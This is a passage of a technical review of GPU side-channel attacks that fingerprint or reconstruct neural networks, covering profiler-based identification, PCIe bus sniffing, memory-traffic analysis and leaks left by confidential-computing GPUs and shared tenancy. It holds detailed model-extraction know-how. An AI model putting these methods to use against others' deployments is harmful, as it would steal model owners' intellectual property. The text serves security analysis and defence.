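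The random forest classified every test profile correctly, compared with 2.8% for guessing. It needed only three features: the total time in a kernel that compares tensors, the average time per call of a batch-normalisation kernel, and the total time in a convolution kernel. None of these kernels is a memory operation. Three other kinds of classifier did as well with these three features as with more than 200.

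This test was easy because the test profiles came from repeat runs, on the same GPU, of programs already in the training data, and the runs barely differed. Most of the classifiers reached the same accuracy when trained on just one profile per network.

In a harder test, the victims were versions of the 36 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with ten outputs instead of 1,000. The classifiers were trained only on the originals. The random forest again scored 100% with three features. Every score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that the test used one profile per network.

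InferNet extended the collection to 60 PyTorch networks and 30 TensorFlow networks from about 21 families, including language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and Gemma. Many networks appear in both frameworks, so the 90 entries cover about 66 distinct designs. InferNet recorded 20 profiles of each entry on the RTX 8000 and another 20 on a Tesla T4, a datacentre GPU.

### How much the memory operations contributed

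Both versions trained the classifiers on different parts of the profile. These are the random forest's scores on held-out profiles of PyTorch networks:

| Features | EZClone, 36 networks | InferNet, 60 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole profile | 100% | 100% |
| Kernels and memory operations | 100% | 100% |
| CUDA calls | 100% | 100% |
| System readings | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| Which entries occur at all | 51.6% | 52.4% |

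To isolate the effect of memory operations, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues removed their 19 features from the second row, leaving 230 kernel features. Accuracy fell by less than 1% for every kind of classifier except AdaBoost, which did badly throughout. InferNet reports a loss of at most 1%, again except for AdaBoost, but its feature counts are inconsistent. The table lists 447 features with memory operations, while the text refers to 450 without them.

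The InferNet team concluded that memory operations contribute little to telling networks apart, but the test supports only the narrower claim that they add little once the kernels are known. GoogLeNet's copy count and its batch-normalisation count both depend on its number of layers, so a classifier that has one may not need the other. Measuring how much the memory operations reveal by themselves would have required training a classifier on those 19 features alone.

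The row for CUDA calls comes closest to such a test, because many of the calls manage memory. But it also includes the call that launches kernels, which InferNet recorded 2,370 times for GoogLeNet and 3,250 times for RoBERTa, so the 100% score in that row can't be attributed to memory. The score also depended on the classifier, since a nearest-neighbour classifier scored only 65.1% on the CUDA calls in EZClone.

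The system readings behind the 60% result don't include the amount of memory in use either. InferNet lists them as two clock speeds, temperature, power and fan speed, though its conclusion includes memory usage among the metrics the attack relies on.

Even that figure may be unreliable. The random forest scored 100% on its training profiles, so it had partly memorised them. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues don't report the order in which they recorded the profiles. If they ran all 50 profiles of a network in a row, the random forest could have used the GPU's temperature to recognise the recording session instead of the network.

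The Jetson study's 98.3% from RAM use alone can't be ranked against EZClone's 100% because the tasks and evidence differed. The Jetson classifier chose among eight families using a full memory trace, while EZClone chose among 36 exact designs without one. The kernel record clearly adds the ability to separate close relatives, such as ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, when the attacker has measured both.

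### Other GPUs, other frameworks and pruned networks

Kernel times depend on the GPU, and accuracy fell when the attacker trained on one GPU and attacked on another. EZClone's best classifier, naive Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence, scored 72% or 75%, depending on which GPU it was trained on. The random forest scored 42% or 44%. InferNet's results are similar, and its naive Bayes classifier still predicted the right family in more than 96% of cases. Both GPUs belong to the same NVIDIA generation, Turing, so the results don't cover newer hardware, where NVIDIA's libraries may use other kernels.

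These tests used only the 25 best kernel features. Neither version tested whether memory operations carry over better, but they might, because the network and the framework determine how many copies a program makes. EZClone's profile of GoogLeNet on the RTX 8000 has 356 copies, and InferNet's profile on the T4 has 354.

Changing the framework similarly reduced accuracy. TensorFlow uses mostly different kernels from PyTorch, and naive Bayes scored 58% when InferNet trained it on PyTorch and tested it on TensorFlow. After training on both frameworks, the random forest returned to 100%. An attacker therefore needs profiles from the victim's framework but doesn't need to know which framework the victim uses.

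Some of InferNet's figures in these tests can't be exactly right. In five entries, a classifier ranks the correct network first more often than in its top five, which is impossible on a single set of tests. The gaps are at most 1.3 percentage points and don't affect the overall pattern.

Both versions also tested pruned networks, in which the developer had set the least important half of the weights to zero. The random forest still identified every pruned network. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues expected this because PyTorch doesn't skip operations on pruned weights. A stored zero also takes as much memory as any other number. InferNet's claim to work on optimised models is based on tests of this kind of pruning. Converting a network to 8-bit numbers would be a harder test, since it changes both the kernels and the memory.

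### Recording the operations through a modified library

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues describe a second technique, which does reconstruct networks. The attacker replaces the victim's copy of PyTorch with a modified one that behaves the same but switches on PyTorch's own profiler, which records each operation together with settings such as filter sizes. Another program translates the record into PyTorch code for a network of the same design. The researchers report that the technique reconstructed all of PyTorch's image networks.

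The translator uses a table that matches recorded operations to layer types, so it needs an entry for every layer type in the victim's network, but not for the network itself. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues report reconstructing only public networks built from standard layers.

This technique requires far more access than any memory readout. The attacker must be able to change the files that the victim's program loads, or make it load others. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues consider a developer who encrypts the model but leaves PyTorch unprotected. But PyTorch has to receive the decrypted weights to use them, so an attacker who controls the library could probably copy the weights too, which would be a much greater loss than the layer sizes.

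### "Architecture extraction" from a measured list

EZClone and InferNet both describe the profile attack as architecture extraction, and InferNet claims "100% model extraction accuracy" in its abstract. But the attack is fingerprinting and doesn't recover any weights.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues call the attack prediction rather than reconstruction, and explicitly assume that the candidate set includes the victim's design. They argue that a correct prediction gives the whole design exactly, whereas reconstruction often makes mistakes. They also argue that companies have good reason to use the best published designs, so a large candidate set will usually be enough.

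That argument is reasonable for an image classifier built on ResNet-50, but it fails for companies that design their own networks, which also have the most to lose. InferNet's test of "future" architectures only measures how quickly an attacker can add a network to the list, which takes about a minute if the attacker has a copy to profile. Unlike the Jetson study, neither version tests unseen variants.

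An attacker who found an unlisted network could still read the totals directly, as with GoogLeNet's 57 layers. The totals wouldn't show the order of the layers or the connections between them. Other attacks that O'Brien Weiss and colleagues review use time-series records to infer these.

### The privileges a profiler needs

The attacker in EZClone has the victim's program as an executable file and runs it under the profiler. This requires more access than spying on another user's job on the same machine, for which Patwari and colleagues needed only readings available to any user. The EZClone scenario fits software that a company sells or licenses to customers. The customer then owns the machine and has administrator rights on it, so restricting the profiler to administrators offers no protection.

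The restriction matters more on a shared machine. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues state that nvprof requires administrator rights unless someone has lifted the requirement. InferNet assumes an ordinary user on a system that still allows profiling, and acknowledges that not every cloud service does.

The requirement may have been weaker than EZClone suggests. NVIDIA describes the rules for the Visual Profiler, which was part of the same toolkit as nvprof. When NVIDIA's restriction on performance counters was in force, ordinary users could neither trace nor profile a program in version 10.1 of the toolkit, but version 10.2, which EZClone used, let them trace one, though still not profile it. EZClone's kernel features are names, counts and durations, which a trace provides, so an ordinary user could have collected them if nvprof followed the same rules.

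Repeating the experiment with current software requires different tools because NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.0* removed nvprof. Its replacements are Nsight Systems for tracing and Nsight Compute for detailed study of kernels. Under the restriction, ordinary users get no results from Nsight Compute. On Linux, the exceptions are users with the system privilege CAP_SYS_ADMIN or, since driver R565, the narrower CAP_PERFMON. The restriction covers performance counters and hardware event records, so a tool that only logs a program's own CUDA calls may still work without either privilege.

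Developers can also disguise the kernel record. O'BrienWeiss's thesis, *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs* (2023), found that carefully placed dummy computation lowers EZClone's success rate. The InferNet paper also suggests random delays and less precise profiler output, but does not test either. Extra kernels and delays need not change how many tensors the program copies to the GPU, so if the victim uses them, the memory operations could become the more reliable part of the profile.

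## What the host still sees of a confidential H100

GPU confidential computing removes the host's usual ways of reading a guest's GPU memory use, but some indirect evidence remains. On NVIDIA's H100, the host can see when the guest's driver calls the GPU's firmware and when it erases memory that a program has released. The host can probably also see how much encrypted data passes between the processor and the GPU. The main published analysis of the H100 did not try to identify a neural network from any of this.

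### Reading the bus before encryption

Before GPUs could encrypt their traffic, a machine's owner could record a neural network's data and commands on their way to the GPU. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, copied whole networks this way. In their scenario, a company sells devices containing its private model, and a customer who wants to avoid the licence fee connects a protocol analyser, which records every packet, to the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU.

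The packets contain the weights but no labels for the layer types. Zhu and colleagues ran networks they already knew to build a database that matched each GPU kernel's code to a layer type. The database also listed where in a kernel's launch command to find settings such as the filter size, the stride and the address of the weights. They then recorded the victim network's packets as it classified a single image. After sorting the packets and discarding the 98% to 99% that were irrelevant, they read the layers and settings from the launch commands and the weights from the data transfers.

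They copied three image classifiers on each of three NVIDIA GPUs. Each copy took 5 to 17 minutes to build and had the same accuracy as the original on 10,000 test images. The largest network had 15 million parameters. A version of VGG-16 with about 500 MB of weights generated slightly more traffic than the analyser could store, but the team expected better equipment to solve this.

The attack reconstructed the full network, including its weights. Its database had to cover the GPU's command formats and the victim's layer types, but not the victim network itself. The attack relied on reading the contents of the traffic, so encrypting the link should stop it. Zhu and colleagues listed encryption first among the possible defences, but noted that ordinary GPUs of the time could not do it.

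Encryption does less against *DeepSniffer* (2020), which does not rely on the contents of the data. Hu, Liang and colleagues used each kernel's running time and the number of bytes it read from and wrote to GPU memory. For networks with branches, they also used the memory addresses. They assumed an attacker who taps the wires between the GPU and its separate memory chips, and argued that the method would work even if the data on those wires were encrypted. They measured the times and volumes with performance counters on a Tesla K40, an older datacentre GPU, rather than by tapping the wires.

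DeepSniffer treats kernels much as speech-recognition software treats sounds. It estimates the likely layer type of each kernel, then looks for the most plausible overall sequence, since some layer types usually follow others. Without the second step, it misidentified 30% of kernels on average and more than half in deeper networks. Hu and colleagues trained and validated it on 8,500 randomly generated networks, then tested it on well-known designs. Its error rate, the number of corrections needed divided by the number of layers, was 1.7% for VGG-19, 4.0% to 6.8% for three ResNets and 14.4% for NASNet, a large network.

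DeepSniffer finds the connections between layers by checking which layers read from addresses that an earlier layer wrote to. Weights don't change during inference, so only activations produce this pattern.

It estimates layer sizes from the bytes read by ReLU layers, which replace negative numbers with zero and fetch nearly all their input from memory. For ResNet-18's first feature map (the output of a convolutional layer), it estimated 803,008 numbers, and the true count is 802,816. The size alone doesn't determine the shape, because 64 channels of 112 by 112 pixels contain as many numbers as 16 channels of 224 by 224. Hu and colleagues picked shapes at random from those that fitted.

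ResNet-18 assigned adversarial images made using these imperfect copies to the attacker's intended class 75.9% of the time, compared with 43% for images made using other ResNets and at most 25.5% for images made using other model families. DeepSniffer therefore comes much closer to reconstructing a network than any of the memory readouts described earlier, although it measures memory traffic rather than footprint.

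### How GPU confidential computing works

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of the mechanism. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out many of the details by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers to log the drivers' activity. They tested on an AMD server with eight H100s and assigned one of the GPUs to a guest.

The guest is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the host doesn't have. AMD's version of this technology is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. The guest leaves part of its memory unencrypted so that it can exchange data with devices, and the host can read that part.

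NVIDIA's driver runs inside the guest, so the host's nvidia-smi has no driver to query. This is true whenever a host assigns a whole GPU to a guest, with or without encryption. Confidential computing adds protection against a host that bypasses nvidia-smi and reads the guest's memory or the GPU's registers directly.

The GPU and the driver set up this protection in several steps:

1. *Secure boot.* The GPU's security processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. The firmware on one of the GPU's processors, the GPU System Processor (GSP), then manages the GPU's resources.
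2. *Session keys.* The driver and the GSP agree on a secret and derive 44 keys from it. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with a security processor called SEC2, and 32 protect the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of GPU memory.
3. *Protected memory.* Most of the GPU's memory becomes a protected region. A firewall blocks the host from this region and from most of the GPU's control registers. Data in the region is unencrypted, because the GPU has to calculate with it.
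4. *Attestation.* The guest checks the GPU's certificates and compares measurements of its firmware with reference values from NVIDIA. If they match, the user can mark the GPU as ready.

The H100 can't read the guest's encrypted memory, so data passes through a staging buffer in the guest's unencrypted memory. Software in the guest encrypts the data and places it in the buffer, and the GPU then fetches it and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way. The host can read the buffer, but it contains only encrypted data.

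NVIDIA also disables the GPU's performance counters in this mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes similar restrictions on the newer B200. Nsight Systems still runs inside the guest, but its CUDA tracing turns off automatically, and CUDA's event timer can return negative durations.

Together, these measures block most of the earlier attacks. The host cannot read weights from PCIe traffic, as in the Hermes attack, or use the counters that supplied DeepSniffer's data. DeepSniffer's attacker would also have to open the H100's package to tap the wires, because the memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package because they are difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

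### What remains of each kind of evidence

The table gives the position for a host that watches a confidential H100. "Shown" means that someone demonstrated it on such a GPU.

| Evidence | Status |
|---|---|
| Free GPU memory | Hidden from nvidia-smi; untested in the registers that remain readable |
| Memory held by each process | Hidden from nvidia-smi; untested in the registers that remain readable |
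| Allocation calls | Contents of firmware calls shown hidden; recognising an allocation untested |
| Memory releases | Erasure commands shown visible; working out the amount untested |
| Encrypted copies | Timing shown to depend on size for small driver transfers; untested for model data |
| Size of the stored model file | Untested |
| Power | Untested |
| Data from the management controller | Untested |

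### Free memory and the register firewall

A host can try to read a GPU's control registers through BAR0, a 16 MB window of addresses on the H100. Gu and colleagues read the whole window in about 4.2 million 4-byte reads. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads, or about 333,000, returned a nonzero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code, and only 1,042 reads returned any other value.

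Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of these 1,042 fields contain, because the company doesn't publish the register specifications. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what the fields do and why the host needs them. There may be more readable fields than the scan found, since a readable register that contains zero looks the same as a blocked one.

The scan doesn't show whether any of the fields tracks memory use. Allocating known amounts of memory in the guest and checking which values change could reveal this, but Gu and colleagues report no such test. If a register held total memory use, the host could see the footprint again. Per-process use is less likely to leak this way, because the GPU's driver records it in the guest's encrypted memory.

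At least one value visible through BAR0 changes while programs run. It is a pointer that the firmware updates each time it logs a memory fault, which occurs when a program accesses an address that isn't currently usable. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare. Faults may be more common in programs that use CUDA's managed memory, where a fault can be the normal signal to move data onto the GPU. For these programs, the pointer might show when new data arrives, though not how much.

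### Whether the host can recognise an allocation call

The driver uses remote procedure calls to ask the GSP to run functions. It writes each request to a queue in unencrypted memory, and the GSP writes its reply to a second queue. Gu and colleagues recorded these calls and identified them using 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. They then read the queues from the hypervisor to see what a host would see.

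The host can find the queues because the driver keeps a table of their addresses, and the first entry in that table is the table's own address. To find the table, the host only has to check whether each 4,096-byte page starts with its own address. The test's guest, with 64 GB of memory, has about 16.8 million pages.

The driver encrypts each call's payload, which contains the command and its parameters, but leaves the header in plain text. The header includes a sequence number and an element count (the number of queue slots the message fills). Two pointers, also in plain text, show which slots the driver and the GSP will use next. The host can therefore count the calls and record when they happen.

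In their appendix, Gu and colleagues add that an element count greater than one can reveal the type of call "with high accuracy". They don't quantify this accuracy, list the counts for different commands, or test whether a host could identify memory allocation requests.

The element count probably wouldn't be enough to identify a memory request. Each slot appears to be one 4,096-byte page, and a memory request needs little more than a size and a few options, so it would fit in a single slot, as would many other short calls. The order and timing of the calls might help, for example if loading a model produces a recognisable burst.

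Gu and colleagues don't trace a memory request from cudaMalloc onwards, so it is also unclear how often an application's requests lead to firmware calls. They do describe how part of the driver updates the GPU's page tables, which map virtual addresses to physical memory. The driver encrypts the update commands, and the GPU encrypts the signals that confirm their completion. The host could notice an update but couldn't read the addresses in it.

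Even if a host could recognise every allocation call, it would learn only the number and timing of the calls, because the sizes would be in the encrypted payload. For the small example network earlier, it would see two PyTorch requests without knowing that they totalled 22 MiB. That isn't enough to reconstruct the layers. It might help with fingerprinting, since a program that always makes 35 requests differs from one that makes 200, but many networks would share the same count.

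### Erasing released memory

When the driver releases GPU memory that may contain sensitive data, it has SEC2 overwrite the memory with zeros. The driver splits a large release into smaller pieces and signs a command for each one. The signatures prevent the host from changing the commands, but Gu and colleagues found that the driver leaves the commands unencrypted. The signals that SEC2 sends when it finishes are also unencrypted.

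The memory erasure comes closer than anything else in the analysis to a readout of memory use. A command to overwrite memory has to specify where to write and how much, so the host may be able to add up the amounts. It could also count the completed pieces of the erasure. Gu and colleagues conclude only that attackers can observe the erasure, and don't try to measure how much memory a program has released.

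If the method works for memory that CUDA programs release, it would mostly reveal what a program held when it ended, because PyTorch normally keeps its memory until then. Large tensors normally have their own segments, so the releases might reveal the tensors' sizes to within 2 MiB if the host could tell where one segment ended and the next began. A vLLM server would reveal much less, because most of the memory it releases would be the cache that fills up the GPU.

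Earlier versions of NVIDIA's driver signed the erasure commands with a key also used for other purposes. Newer versions have two dedicated keys, one for signing and one for encryption. The encryption key was unused when Gu and colleagues examined the driver, and they speculate that NVIDIA may use it to protect the commands later. They disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper doesn't include a reply from the company.

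### The size and timing of encrypted copies

Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 small transfers between the driver and the GSP from the guest's start to its shutdown, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. These transfers did not carry a network's weights. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the call itself took up most of that time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

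A host that timed these calls could therefore tell a 4,096-byte transfer from a much smaller one. The team took its measurements with modified software inside the guest and describes the leak as potential. It recommends making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

Applications send their weights and inputs through CUDA, and Gu and colleagues mark both the confidentiality and integrity of this path as unknown. NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code of CUDA's runtime or its user-level driver. The team intercepted calls to OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and saw that CUDA obtained keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but they could not follow the data from there. They therefore describe their account of how CUDA protects weights, kernel code and launch commands as speculative.

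Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, provide better evidence on the weights, though they tested the B200 and measured performance, not security. While copying 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the guest, they recorded 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption function, which processed 8.44 GiB in total. CUDA evidently encrypts bulk copies in this direction in pieces of about 517 KB. The encrypted total was only about 2% larger than the data, so a host that could measure it could estimate well how much the program copied.

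Loading the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits would require about 31,000 such pieces. Counting them would give the host a size estimate that doesn't depend on the footprint, so it would work even for a vLLM server that fills the GPU with its cache. This assumes that the host can tell each time the guest refills the buffer and doesn't mistake other traffic for weights.

The timing of individual copies could reveal more. These are the speeds that Asad and Grunseid measured on the B200, with the time per copy calculated from them:

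| Size of copy | Speed | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 31 microseconds |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 microseconds |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 50 microseconds |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 140 microseconds |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | 1.7 milliseconds |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 7 milliseconds |

Copies of up to 64 KB take nearly the same time, while the time for copies above 1 MB rises almost in proportion to their size. For the earlier dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, copying the 16,384,000 bytes of weights would take about 1.7 milliseconds, so a host that could time the copy to within 1% could estimate the size to within 1%. Copying the 4,000 bytes of biases would take about 31 microseconds, but copying 40 bytes or 40,000 bytes would take about as long. The host would therefore lack the exact bias size that made the layer easy to solve.

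PyTorch's merging of memory requests would not protect against this, because a program may still copy each tensor separately, as in InferNet's profiles. If the host could detect where each copy began and ended, it would have an ordered list of approximate tensor sizes, which is more than the driver's allocation trace contains. An attacker could try to reconstruct the network from that list, but neither Gu and colleagues nor Asad and Grunseid tested this.

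### The timing of kernels

*Telekine* (2020) showed that the timing of GPU kernels can reveal information even when the host can't read any data. It described an attack on a GPU with confidential computing, several years before NVIDIA sold one. In the attack, a cloud provider's administrator measures how long each kernel takes and uses the times to classify the images that a customer's network is processing. The attack distinguished two classes of image with 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With more classes it was less accurate but still better than chance.

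The attack revealed information about the inputs, not the network. It is still relevant because DeepSniffer also relied partly on kernel times, which are likely to differ much more between two networks than between two images run through the same network. It is unknown how well DeepSniffer would work with kernel times alone.

*Telekine* proposed preventing such attacks by making all communication with the GPU follow a pattern that doesn't depend on secret data. This slowed the training of image networks by 10% to 22%. NVIDIA's confidential computing doesn't appear to include such a defence, and Gu and colleagues' timing results show that it doesn't equalise the timing of even the driver's own transfers.

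Whether the host can observe individual kernels on current GPUs depends on how CUDA launches them, and accounts of this differ. Asad and Grunseid report that every launch on the B200 goes through an encrypted call to the GSP, which adds about 12 microseconds. If those calls use the queues described above, the host could count kernels from the plain-text sequence numbers. Gu and colleagues, using an H100 with older drivers, found that launches happened mostly inside CUDA's closed software, where the team couldn't observe them.

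Asad and Grunseid built a test program that imitates a 36-layer language model. For each token, it launches five matrix multiplications per layer and one more for the output, or 181 kernels in total. A host that could count the launches per token would have a strong clue to the number of layers.

CUDA graphs would hide this count, because the program submits the whole sequence of kernels as one unit. Operators have good reason to use them, since confidential computing made a step of the test program 2.41 times slower without a graph but only 1.04 times slower with one. A host watching a well-tuned server may therefore see one launch per token rather than one per kernel.

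### The model file, power and the management controller

A host that also provides the guest's disk can estimate a model's size without using the GPU. Guests normally encrypt their disks, and Gu and colleagues mention the Linux tool LUKS as a common choice. Encryption hides the contents of each block, but the host can still count the blocks the guest reads. To estimate the parameter count, the host can divide the number of bytes a server reads before it starts answering requests by the bytes per parameter, as with a drop in free memory. If the guest downloads its model instead, the host would see a similar volume of encrypted network traffic.

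This may be the easiest evidence for a host to collect, and the GPU's protections don't affect it. The file size could even identify a public model. An operator could disguise the size by padding the file or reading unrelated data at the same time. Gu and colleagues did not test any of this because they studied only the path between processor and GPU.

Anyone who can measure the server's electricity supply can also still observe its power use. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing left the B200's energy use unchanged, or sometimes lowered it slightly because the GPU spent more time waiting for data, so the differences in power between networks should largely remain. *Energon* identified families of language models from power and temperature alone, but it read both through nvidia-smi, which this host can't use for the guest's GPU. An external power probe doesn't need nvidia-smi,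 but one that covers a whole server would mix the power of all its GPUs, which makes it harder to single out one guest's network.

Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators monitor and control the machine without using its operating system. The data it collects, called out-of-band telemetry, doesn't pass through the guest's driver, so it could in principle include readings that nvidia-smi no longer provides to the host. Gu and colleagues list the controller among the interfaces that an attacker may use to change the GPU's configuration, but they did not examine what it reports. Temperature and power are the most likely readings. If the controller also reported how much GPU memory was in use, the host would have the footprint again, so this would be worth testing.

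### Blackwell and direct access to guest memory

NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, still used staging buffers in 2026. Gu and colleagues cite release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver, according to which both Hopper and Blackwell transfer encrypted data only through such buffers. Asad and Grunseid found the same arrangement on the B200 with driver 595.71.05, so the evidence from encrypted copies probably applies to both generations.

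The clearest change is that Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs. Hopper's mode for assigning several GPUs to one guest encrypts the PCIe links but not NVLink, so someone who tapped NVLink could read the activations that the GPUs exchange. Encryption doesn't reduce the amount of traffic, which depends on the network's layer sizes and on how the operator divides the network among the GPUs.

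Blackwell also reserves 700 MB of GPU memory when confidential computing is on, regardless of the workload. This gives no information about the network, but an observer inside the guest would also have to subtract it when estimating a model's size.

A larger change, called Trusted I/O, would let the GPU read and write the guest's encrypted memory directly. The guest would first verify the GPU, and hardware at both ends would encrypt the PCIe link. The processor must also support this, and Intel calls its version TDX Connect while AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. Linux gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and its developers plan to add the rest in later versions.

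With Trusted I/O, the host would no longer have a staging buffer to watch. If NVIDIA also moved the firmware queues and the erasure commands into the guest's encrypted memory, the host could no longer read the plain-text headers or observe released memory. Someone with a protocol analyser on the PCIe link could still count and time the encrypted packets.

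## Other processes in the same guest and other tenants on the same GPU

GPU confidential computing protects a guest from the host but does not protect programs inside the guest from one another. According to NVIDIA's documentation, another program in the victim's guest can still read the GPU's memory use, much as it could on an ordinary machine. Tenants in other virtual machines cannot see the GPU at all, because NVIDIA assigns each confidential GPU to a single guest. A program that shares the victim's GPU can also identify a known network without reading the GPU's memory use, by timing its own work.

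### Memory readouts inside a confidential guest

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that NVIDIA wants existing CUDA programs to run in confidential mode without changes. Some of those programs check how much GPU memory is free before they request any, so removing that readout would break them.

NVIDIA restricts some readings besides the performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the server's management controller gets only anonymous information about the card's health, so the host should not be able to read memory use through it. They list no restriction on reading memory use inside the guest. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that polls free memory there, so this conclusion is based on the documentation.

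Developers can re-enable the counters by switching the GPU to CC-DevTools mode, which keeps the encryption on. If an administrator left a guest in this mode after debugging, a program with permission to read the counters could try the 2018 attack on the input layer.

In its nvidia-smi manual, NVIDIA marks most options that change the GPU's settings as requiring administrator rights, but not the options that query memory and list running processes.

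An observer would have learned little more than that someone was running Python from the sample output on San Diego State University's computing pages, which comes from an ordinary cluster. The GPU had 30,884 of its 32,480 MiB in use, and the process list showed one program, /usr/bin/python, with 31,181 MiB. That is 297 MiB more than the total in use, so the two figures can't both be exact. The GPU was idle, which suggests that the program's framework had reserved nearly all the memory in advance, as TensorFlow does by default.

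The same observer may be able to identify the model without memory evidence. On most Linux systems, any user can read the commands that started other users' programs, and the command that starts a model server often includes the model's name.

### Records of finished processes

The driver can also keep a record of each process after it has ended. According to NVIDIA's *Accounting Statistics*, these records cover GPU utilisation and other statistics over the process's lifetime. They include the most memory the process held at any time, so an observer who arrived after the victim had finished could still learn its peak footprint.

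Accounting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on or clear the records. The documentation for the functions that read the records lists no such requirement. The driver keeps the records in a buffer of limited size, where records of new processes overwrite the oldest ones, and it discards them all when it unloads.

A peak footprint is a single number, so an observer could use it to estimate the model's size but not to reconstruct its layers. Even the size estimate would fail for a vLLM server that fills the GPU with its cache.

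### Permissions, containers and the Multi-Process Service

An administrator can't easily hide total memory use from people who are allowed to run GPU programs. On Linux, CUDA programs and monitoring tools reach the driver through the same device files, so blocking access to those files to hide the readouts would also stop users from running GPU programs.

Containers hide more information about which processes are using the GPU. A container packages a program with its own view of the file system and running processes, while sharing the operating system with other containers. It usually numbers its processes separately, so nvidia-smi inside a container often can't match the driver's process IDs to the processes visible there, and the process list may be empty. The GPU's total memory use doesn't depend on process IDs and normally stays visible. An observer in a neighbouring container would then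 see the footprint change but not which program changed it, which hardly matters if only one other container uses the GPU.

NVIDIA's Confidential Containers provide much stronger separation than ordinary containers because they run in their own virtual machine. Containers share a guest only if they are placed in the same virtual machine.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Veiled Pathways* that the Multi-Process Service (MPS) can limit each program's share of the processors and memory, but the programs still share caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware.

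Miao and colleagues, running programs under MPS on a GeForce RTX 3080, could still read figures for the whole GPU through NVML without administrator rights. One was the GPU's memory clock speed, which stayed at 405 MHz while the GPU was idle and rose to 9,251 MHz when another program launched a kernel, even an empty one. This shows that MPS leaves GPU-wide readings open to every program, so it is unlikely to hide free memory, which is also a GPU-wide reading. The experiment used clock speed to pass messages between two cooperating programs, so it does not show that clock speed can identify a network.

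### Identifying a network from another virtual machine

A hypervisor can divide one physical GPU into virtual GPUs and give one to each virtual machine. Each virtual machine then has its own driver and GPU memory, so its memory readouts cover only its own programs. The host can also withhold performance counters. Together, these measures remove both kinds of evidence used in "Rendered Insecure".

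*Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) showed that a spy in one virtual machine could still distinguish a few known networks while a victim classified images in another. The two machines shared an Intel HD530, a small graphics processor built into a desktop CPU.

The spy timed its own kernel, which read a number from a random place in an array in GPU memory, squared it and wrote it back. A victim using the same memory and arithmetic units slowed the kernel down by an amount that varied with the victim's work. Liu and colleagues describe the running time as a low-resolution substitute for a performance counter.

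For each workload, they recorded 1,000 sequences of 1,000 running times each. From every sequence they calculated more than 1,200 features, such as the mean and skewness, and kept the 400 most useful. They trained on 80% of the sequences and tested on the rest.

The victim ran one of five networks: VGG-16, AlexNet or one of three versions of GoogLeNet. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier each identified the network with 100% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. AdaBoost did poorly, with an F1 score of only 0.50. In a separate test, the random forest distinguished between an idle desktop, a 4K video and a computer game with an F1 score of 0.95.

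The five-network test was fingerprinting, because the spy only chose among networks that it had already measured, although Liu and colleagues call it model extraction and write that the attacker can "steal" another user's model. There were also few networks to choose from, and they differed a lot in how heavily they used the GPU. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the 1,000 sequences for each network came from separate runs. If the sequences came from one long run, the accuracy may be too high because the training data would contain near-copies of the test sequences, as in the MIT challenge.

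The experiment still showed that separate drivers and separate memory are not enough to isolate two machines from each other. The machines took turns on the same processor, and each could measure the other's effect.

### What a MIG partition reports about its neighbours

NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs offer MIG, a stricter division than the one Liu and colleagues tested. NVIDIA states that MIG can divide a GPU into as many as seven instances with separate memory, caches and cores. Virtual GPUs can also run on top of MIG. NVIDIA says that tenants in different instances then use separate hardware, while tenants in the same instance take turns.

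Each MIG instance has its own memory, so a neighbour that loads a large model should not change a tenant's free-memory reading. The driver also disables accounting on a GPU in MIG mode and doesn't let anyone enable it, which removes the records of finished processes.

Miao and colleagues found that MIG instances still share the PCIe connection to the CPU, and that the GPU divides this connection's bandwidth among them according to demand. When one instance copies a lot of data, copies to another can slow down. Miao and colleagues used this slowdown to pass information between instances that are supposed to be isolated. An observer might also be able to estimate the size of a neighbour's model from how long the slowdown lasts as the model loads. However, other traffic would disturb the measurement, and the disk, rather than PCIe, may limit the loading speed.

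### Whether confidential guests can share a GPU

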